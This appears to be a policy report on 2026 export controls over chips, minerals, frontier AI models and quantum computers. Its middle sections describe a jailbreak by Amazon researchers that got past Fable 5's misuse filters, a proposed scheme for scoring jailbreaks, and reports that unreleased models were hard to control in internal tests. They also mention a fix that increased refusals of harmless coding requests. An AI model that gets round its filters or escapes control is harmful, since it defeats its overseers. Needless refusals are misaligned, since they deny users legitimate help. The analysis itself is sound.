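Chatham House accepts that controls have limited Chinese compute but doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because developers such as DeepSeek keep finding ways to achieve more with less compute. However, a developer with seven times the compute can apply the same methods on a larger scale. Chatham House is more convincing when it argues that the controls burden allies. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead, while within two years the United States has introduced a worldwide licence system, dropped it, relaxed the rules for China and then tightened them for South-East Asia. Chatham House still wants the United States and its partners to control access to computing power, but jointly and at several layers, including the cloud.

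### China's controls on minerals

In December 2024, one day after the United States extended its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some superhard materials to American buyers, and tightened its checks on graphite exports. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar, power electronics and some specialised chips. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, a measure the Cairo Review essay links to stoppages at electric-car factories. It greatly expanded the licensing requirements in October 2025.

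The two governments then called a truce. China suspended the October measures and the December 2024 ban. The United States suspended for a year a rule extending its own controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). China extended its suspensions by only two months when they came up for renewal in November 2026. The October controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology can return after 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and the ban on gallium and the other materials can return after 27 January. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who calls the extension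 a sign of goodwill. The article also notes that a separate ban on supplying the American military remained in force.

Other countries could eventually replace China's supply of these materials, since gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium and many countries have the ore. But new refineries take years to build, and China can stop exports in a day. The threat seems to have affected how the United States enforces its own rules. When asked in November why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

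## Who decides which countries may use the strongest AI models?

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI restricted chips and the tools for making them. That month the US government restricted two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from the American company Anthropic. The strongest models are closed, so customers send their requests to computers that someone else controls. The developer, its home government, and the cloud provider whose data centres run the model can each block access.

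### Anthropic chooses its own users

Anthropic itself first decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. It announced the model in early April 2026, but judged it too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes these partners as a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. The partners could repair such flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool.

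On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a part in these decisions. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a review with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its ability to attack computer systems.
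2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers could decline to take part. The order also stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for general use, was the same underlying model with filters around it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system passed requests for risky help with hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could therefore use most of the new model's capabilities, and only the filters blocked access to the rest.

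### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after Fable 5's public release. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or a second Anthropic model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

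The legal device was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, uses to tell a single company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, and the letter need not be public. BIS can also control a technology by publishing a rule and inviting comments, but that takes longer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never applied one so broadly.

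*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a strange basis for a rule that applied equally to foreigners with no link to those services, such as a Norwegian hospital. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual reason to worry about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner.

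### Is using a model an export?

Export law fits a model's weights fairly well, because they are technology that a company could send abroad. But people who use Fable 5 never receive the weights. They only send text and get text back. The government also relied on the concept of a deemed export, which means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's home country. Whether export law covers the use of Fable 5 therefore depends largely on whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

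Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat access to an AI model as an export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules for ordinary software also count against the government's position. The definition of a deemed export covers source code, which people write and read, but leaves out object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can work back from object code to source code with time and difficulty.

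The government's best reply is that a rival may gradually acquire a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that if providing object code does not count as a release despite the risk of slow extraction, neither should providing access to a model. This may underrate the threat, given the scale of copying that US agencies allege against Chinese companies. Even so, distillation would justify limits on customers who send enormous numbers of prompts, while the directive covered even a single question from a tourist.

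BIS had previously taken the opposite position. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

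Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building a cyberweapon. This would address a problem Just Security has pointed out, that an adversary can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. But the theory would support a ban only on dangerous answers, and the letter restricted the models themselves.

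A court may never decide whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had, but the directive ended a week later. The rule on remote access published in November covers chips but not models.

### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of their report. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the finding was.

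Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In this account, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, which Sacks said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who also said the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

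Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

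Anthropic's account is more detailed and easier to check because it names the models the company tested. But the company had a great deal of money at stake, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, tested the old and new filters and found both extremely strong. If so, the claim of grave danger would be hard to support with the technical evidence alone. The government may have known more than it published, for example about who was trying to use the bypass.

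Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's filters. Anthropic proposes to score each one on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By the first measure, a jailbreak that yields only what GPT-5.5 would do anyway hardly justifies a recall. Officials who regard the model behind the filters as a weapon have reason to take any jailbreak seriously, because the next one might expose more. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

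Other explanations have less support. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass. Some people saw the controls as punishment, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. That suspicion was hard to dismiss because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

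### How the models came back

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because officials were not yet willing to rely on Fable 5's filters but would trust users they had vetted.

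Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. It also promised officials early access to its most capable new models, with staff and compute to help test them. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

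Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to them, but said it was coordinating with the government on when it could do so.

### Approval without orders

OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, without a public order to do so. On 26 June it previewed the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation that it was acting at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to launch the model for everyone.

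OpenAI limited the preview of its new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). There were also reports that G7 allies had been refused access. Whether or not any ally had asked, the limit excluded the other six G7 members, nine days after Trump and Altman had attended a G7 meeting in France. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

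Officials then became involved in choosing individual users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July that Anthropic now needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners, as did OpenAI for Daybreak, a similar programme. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary it can be when a company that declines may face export controls at a few hours' notice. This had just happened to OpenAI's main competitor.

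The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the review. They met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It would reportedly exempt some open-weight models from the review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

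### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models before release, with the developers' consent. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

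Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British testers. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This sequence matches the June order, under which the government sees a model before other trusted partners. Britain's official testers had to wait for access until after the US government, although Britain is an ally and their work could help make the model safer for Americans too.

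The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Britain also had expertise to offer, since Bloomberg describes its institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A country without a strong testing institute would have had less to bargain with. Restoring the testers' access to unreleased models is different from letting British hospitals and banks use them.

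### Models that stay inside the company

By December the companies themselves were restricting access more. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause applies to Americans as well as foreigners.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. It also said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

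If companies keep their best models for themselves, a foreign government could fall further behind even if its citizens have the same products as Americans, because the developers could use the stronger models for their research. The US government might also have access to those models, since Anthropic has promised it access before broad release. If Britain's testers keep their access, they could narrow the gap in knowledge between the US government and one of its allies.

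### Telling the three gatekeepers apart

The decisions of 2026 came from different places, though the effect on a foreign user was often the same.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Chosen partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, in many countries | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside the company | The Commerce Department for foreigners; Anthropic for everyone else |
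| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A few American partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again | Anthropic, after the department lifted its controls |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Some American organisations | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
| 30 November | New frontier models | No general release | Anthropic |

A company can restrict access more precisely than a government can. It can block one kind of request while answering the rest, as Fable 5's filters do, and it can change its restrictions within an hour. It also has a reason to lift them, because it wants customers. The home government has fewer tools but can override the company. A contract with Anthropic did not protect foreign customers in June, and a customer who has good relations with a developer may still know nothing about the officials who approve the developer's partner list.

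Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the directive. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and, as a cloud provider, sold access to its models. Alex Stamos, a security expert interviewed by Tech Policy Press, saw nothing wrong in the research, because a provider that hosts a model has to do part of the safety work. Amazon had a financial reason not to harm Anthropic, but its position let it examine the model closely and take its concerns to the government. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives were among those who raised the alarm.

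Cloud providers also affect when access returns. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft it said only that access would return as soon as possible. A foreign organisation that rents a closed model through a cloud therefore depends on two companies and at least one government. Switching from Amazon to Google would change only the cloud provider, not the developer or the government.

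### The safety case and the missing criteria

The case for restricting access starts with the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic, only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. A criminal with an unfiltered copy could attack banks, hospitals and power companies on a scale that used to require a large team of specialists. Defenders who get the model first can find and repair the same flaws. Small organisations are slow to make repairs, so the June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. A 30-day delay disadvantages other users, but probably does much less harm than a serious attack on an electricity grid would.

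This argument supports giving the model to defenders first, but it gives much less support to sorting people by nationality. Banks in Frankfurt and New York run much of the same software and face the same attackers, so leaving the German bank out of the first group makes it an easier target. A nationality test would also let in American criminals. Nationality is a more reasonable test for people who work for hostile intelligence services, but they are the least likely to give their real names. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, says that AI companies' security would not stop an adversary state from stealing the models. If he is right, strict rules about customers would not prevent theft, the most dangerous way for an adversary to get them.

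In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) accept that export controls on a model with strong hacking abilities could be justifiable, but think denying access will fail. They argue that foreign customers learn from each sudden withdrawal that American AI is a risk, and turn to Chinese alternatives. They also note that foreign researchers make up a large part of the technical staff at American laboratories. The June directive barred these researchers, including some Anthropic might have needed to repair the filters, from the models they had helped build.

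Many critics object less to the government's power than to how it used that power. Amodei had argued days before the directive that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. It warns that without published criteria, an administration could secretly give one political party's campaign early access and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders would have no way of finding out.

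Officials have fair reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could teach people how to hack, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may become a trusted partner, how long a decision takes or how to appeal. Just Security asked the Commerce Department in June to publish the nature of the threat and what a company must do to have a restriction lifted. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the whole framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had shown the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers.

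The secrecy is worse for foreigners, who can't vote for the officials concerned and have little standing to question them. Under the Biden administration's caps on chips, each country at least knew how much it could buy. No government outside the United States knows what would qualify its hospitals or its cyber defence agency for early access to the next model like Mythos.

### How allies reacted

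Britain regained access for its testers and began pushing for international rules. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so the two governments disagree about regulation even when they share models.

The Japanese AI company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the directive, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from Alibaba a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser count all three as responses to Washington. The models themselves cannot have been responses, since nobody develops one in a day or two, but the way their makers promoted them plausibly was. The promotion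 suggests that the makers expected customers to be worried.

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks other countries may choose AI sovereignty even if that leaves them with worse models. He compares American control of frontier models with China's control of magnets. War on the Rocks gives a similar warning about unpredictable pauses, and argues for a proper review body with the mandatory powers that the June order ruled out. Such a body could still refuse access to foreigners, but they would know whom to ask for it.

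Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to enforce its rules for the most capable general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe. Developers must assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The rules do not give the EU a way to obtain a model that Anthropic has decided not to release, or that the US government has told it to keep in the United States.

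## Is quantum computing heading for the same split?

Governments began restricting exports of quantum computers before the machines could do much that ordinary computers cannot. The governments had two future uses in mind, breaking the encryption that protects most of the internet and simulating molecules and materials. Both need much larger machines than anyone had announced by the end of 2026.

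### The machines at the end of 2026

A logical qubit is one error-protected qubit built from several physical ones. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) summarised tests in which Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits to run an optimisation method on 12 logical ones, with 2,132 physical two-qubit operations. The researchers did not establish that the whole calculation was fault-tolerant, meaning that it would keep errors under control from start to finish. Ur Rehman reports that Quantinuum describes its later calculation on Helios as both fault-tolerant and universal, meaning that its basic operations are enough to build any quantum program.

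Infleqtion, an American company that uses uncharged atoms as qubits, made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms. The company's code detects errors without correcting them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*), so operators have to throw away any run in which an error appears. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of error, 37 per cent of 100-step runs would be error-free, but only 0.004 per cent of 1,000-step runs would be.

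Breaking encryption takes billions of steps. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a machine with just under a million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit key of the widely used RSA system in less than a week. It would need about 1,400 logical qubits. Six years earlier, Gidney and a colleague had estimated 20 million physical qubits, so better methods alone had cut the requirement twentyfold. Hughes reports that the record on Helios suggests fault-tolerant machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. Even so, if every step failed at that record rate of 0.0005 per cent, a calculation of 6.5 billion steps would produce more than 30,000 errors.

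### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Two computers that have never met can agree on a secret key by using public-key cryptography. Each publishes one number and keeps a related number private. In RSA, the public number N is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. Peter Shor, an American mathematician, showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could do it:

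1. Choose a number a and look at the remainders when N divides a, a², a³ and so on. They repeat in a cycle. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the cycle has length 4.
2. Raise a to half that length: 7² = 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5. These are the primes.

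(If a choice of a doesn't work, the attacker tries another.) For a 2,048-bit N, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of a vast number of powers, then make the wrong cycle lengths largely cancel out, so that a measurement reveals the right one. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. Ciphers that use a shared secret key, such as AES, resist quantum attacks much better if the key is long enough.

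An attacker can start before the machine exists by copying encrypted traffic now and storing it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing this, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, gives the resulting deadline:

last safe date for the old encryption = arrival of the quantum computer − years the data must stay secret

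Suppose a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in 2036. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years needs new encryption from 2026, and a health record that must stay secret for thirty years needed it from 2006, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a rival has already stored. Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. An American executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 for agreeing keys and 2031 for signatures in the most important government systems.

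The first owner of such a machine could break little more than fifty keys a year, based on Gidney's estimate of just under a week per key. Many services now use a fresh key for every connection, so the owner could not read everything and would probably target other governments' secrets rather than people's online shopping.

### What the machines could do for chemistry

Simulation could be worth more money. A full description of 50 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^50 numbers, about a million billion. Chemists therefore rely on approximations, which work poorly for some catalysts and magnetic materials. Qubits obey the same physics as electrons and can represent the electrons' joint state directly.

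The owner of a quantum computer can sell discoveries made with it. A country without one could still buy a new drug or a better battery, though at the patent holder's price. The gain from codebreaking is much harder to share, because it lasts only while the target keeps using the broken code.

### Export controls and closed projects

In 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the United States and several other countries adopted nearly identical export controls on quantum computers. Many of them would normally have agreed such rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. But the group needs consensus and Russia, a member, can block it, so they wrote national rules instead. The EU added similar controls to its common list in 2025.

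Whether a machine needs a licence depends on its number of working physical qubits and on how often a basic two-qubit operation fails. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs one if its error rate is 0.01 per cent or lower. With 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The limit rises in steps after that, and every machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence. Helios had 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 per cent at its launch in November 2025, so it fell outside this test, but it would have met it with two more qubits of the same quality. The governments have not published their reasons for these thresholds, so it is hard to judge whether they match any real danger.

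The controls also cover some parts, including very cold refrigerators and the electronics that work inside them. The American rule lets companies export to countries with equivalent controls without applying for individual licences. Applications to export to China are likely to be refused. Like the controls on AI chips before November 2026, these controls apply to goods and technology that cross a border, and do not by themselves stop a foreigner from renting time on a machine that has not been exported.

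Research has become more closed too. The US government put eight Chinese organisations on its export blacklist in 2021 over quantum technology with military uses, and 22 more in May 2024. Since January 2025, it has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers. *Bridging the quantum divides* (Ten Holter, Inglesant and colleagues, 2022) had already described a trend towards protectionism, citing Britain's law on screening investments and the tailored security agreements that the US government may require of individual companies. Even agreements to cooperate, such as the one between Britain and the United States, followed national interests. Ten Holter and colleagues feared that such measures would turn research into a race between powerful nations.

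Allies have shut each other out as well. In March 2021 the European Commission drafted rules for its research programme, Horizon Europe, that would have barred British, Swiss and Israeli organisations from quantum and space projects, though all three countries had long taken part in EU research. The Commission wanted to protect Europe's strategic autonomy, but scientists and several member governments objected that the projects would lose some of their best partners. In June the Commission dropped the blanket exclusion and let the three countries join many of the projects if they gave security assurances. Wider political disputes then delayed Britain's entry into the whole programme until 2024 and Switzerland's until 2025.

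American officials restrict quantum computing mostly because of what an adversary could do with it, so they exempt allies that also deny those adversaries access. European officials worry more about depending on a supplier that might cut them off, so even a friendly country's company can look like a risk, especially if it might later buy a European supplier. A country on good terms with everyone may therefore do better under a policy aimed at security than under one aimed at sovereignty.

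The contrast is one of emphasis, since EU states apply the export controls too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a statement by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, describing cooperation with AI companies as "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". The European Commission now wants to speed up its planned Quantum Act, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).

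### One quantum divide or four?

Ten Holter and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, think quantum computing could repeat the mistakes of ordinary, or classical, computing. Much like the Australian researchers Roberson interviewed, they expect rich Western countries, large technology companies and China to get useful machines first. Their evidence comes mostly from older technologies. Smartphone use was 81.6 per cent in the United States and 18.4 per cent in Pakistan. In Argentina's poor neighbourhoods, one in four primary-school children left school at some point in 2020 because they lacked an internet connection.

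The smartphone figures show that a technology can spread very unevenly even without gatekeeping, since Pakistanis needed money and coverage rather than a foreign government's permission. The comparison with classical computing is therefore better evidence for delayed access than for permanent exclusion. The 2024 export controls came closer to the protectionism that Ten Holter and colleagues feared.

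Ten Holter and colleagues are also sceptical that cloud access will solve the problem. IBM has offered free use of a quantum computer over the internet since 2016, and Amazon rents out time on several machines. But they point out that companies do this partly to tie in customers, and that users still need expertise found in only a few places. Even if companies shared their knowledge, a few might still dominate, as happened with the internet despite its open standards. They recommend an international effort by governments to secure fair access, agreements between governments and large technology companies, and joint research on responsible uses. They don't say who would pay, or what would persuade a government to give up what it sees as a military advantage.

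Gercek and Seskir (2024), in *Navigating the Quantum Divide(s)*, argue that most of this literature treats the problem too narrowly, as a matter of who has access. They recall an American official who compared the digital divide to wanting a Mercedes and not being able to have one. People may have a technology and lack the skills to use it, or not want it at all. Gercek and Seskir propose four divides:

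- In science, between researchers who have the new tools and those who do not.
- In technologies, where an early choice of one design makes it costly to change later.
- Between countries at different levels of development.
- Within societies, between people who benefit and people who don't.

Brain scanners are one example from science. Conventional machines that map the brain's magnetic fields need bulky cooling equipment, and only about 200 were in use worldwide in 2022. Quantum sensors can now do the same job in a device like a bicycle helmet, so scientists can study people while they walk or play table tennis. In principle, this makes the method available to many more laboratories. But the teams that already know how to analyse the data will probably buy the helmets first, which could initially widen the gap between laboratories.

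Gercek and Seskir add that some remedies for the four divides conflict. They note that the World Bank has advised countries to build data infrastructure at home, but argue that new infrastructure depends on older infrastructure, so a drive for self-sufficiency favours countries that already have some. A government that buys one national quantum computer might also commit its scientists to a design that later loses to a competing one.

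### How quantum computing differs from AI compute

| | AI compute | Quantum computing | Likely effect on a dependent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | In daily use by businesses and governments | Mostly tests and research | Losing access now would do much less harm |
| Hardware | Mostly Nvidia designs, made by TSMC | Charged atoms, uncharged atoms, superconducting circuits and light all compete | More possible sellers, but a higher risk of buying the wrong machine |
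| Access | Customers rent, but developers hold back some of the best models | Companies have rented out machines since the early prototypes | Students can learn without a national machine, as long as the owners allow it |
| Specialised parts | Lithography machines, advanced factories, memory | Refrigerators, lasers, rare isotopes and control electronics | Some chokepoints, several of them outside the United States |

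The variety of designs is the biggest advantage for countries that want to buy quantum computers. Finnish, French, Austrian and Canadian companies sell the machines or time on them, as do American and Chinese ones, whereas only a few countries have companies that sell leading accelerators. Buyers could quickly lose this choice if one design became dominant. Its makers would attract the investment and the engineers, and companies working on other designs would have to start again.

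Superconducting quantum computers work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Their refrigerators come from a few specialised companies, the best known being Bluefors in Finland, and most use helium-3, a gas that governments obtain largely as a by-product of maintaining nuclear weapons. The refrigerators and the gas are chokepoints only for certain designs. A machine that holds atoms with lasers can work without such a refrigerator, and Chinese companies have begun making their own refrigerators.

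Quantity matters less for quantum computing than for AI, because a single excellent quantum computer might be enough to read another government's old messages. That makes an early lead more valuable for espionage. It also makes catching up cheaper, because a group of countries would need to match one machine rather than a whole industry.

The first of the four steps in the argument for fearing gatekeepers therefore looks stronger for quantum computing in developing countries, as UNESCO's survey suggested. Restrictions exist, but they mostly target China and other adversaries. The weakest step is the claim that everyone else will need the leaders' permission to be safe.

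### The defence is public

A country can protect itself from quantum computers without having one, because post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers. It relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve. The US standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition in 2016 and received 82 proposals from 25 countries. It published the first three standards in 2024. Two of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They depend on the extreme difficulty of finding certain lattice points close to the origin or to another given point. The third standard depends only on hash functions, which turn any message into a short fingerprint.

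Anyone can download these standards and free software that implements them. NIST cannot withdraw a copy, and no company can switch it off. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the protection without doing anything. New phones in other countries, including those in Nairobi, can receive the same update.

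This is a strong reply to the fear of quantum gatekeepers. The owner of a codebreaking machine can read only messages protected by the old encryption, and anyone still using it can protect their future messages by switching. A state that switches in time would still lack the machine's benefits for chemistry, but it would not depend on the machine's owner for security.

The reply depends on the new mathematics remaining secure. Bouke warns that a breakthrough against lattices would weaken both key agreement and signatures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems. It said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". According to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the NCSC judged that the research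 did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Several national agencies require users to combine a new algorithm with an old one or with a more conservative new one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

### Who can afford to migrate?

Even free software has to be installed in every system that needs it. An organisation must first find where it uses the old encryption, which may include payment terminals, identity cards and machines whose makers no longer exist. It then has to replace libraries, certificates and sometimes hardware in an order that keeps everything working. The new signatures are also larger, which is awkward for small devices. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, whereas one from a mid-sized version of the main lattice standard is 3,309 bytes. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating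 American civilian agencies would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding military and intelligence systems.

Bouke's 2026 model is an attempt to measure which countries can manage this, and it separates readiness from control. Readiness includes having a strategy, an inventory of encryption, skills and working deployments. Control means that a country's own institutions can design, implement or validate post-quantum cryptography. To count as a maker, a country must show lasting ability in at least one of those three. Bouke scored 57 actors from public evidence:

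| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Makers across the whole stack | 15 |
| Makers mainly through research | 5 |
| Strong in cryptography generally, without control of the post-quantum kind | 11 |
| Ready to adopt, without making | 1 |
| Dependent | 25 |

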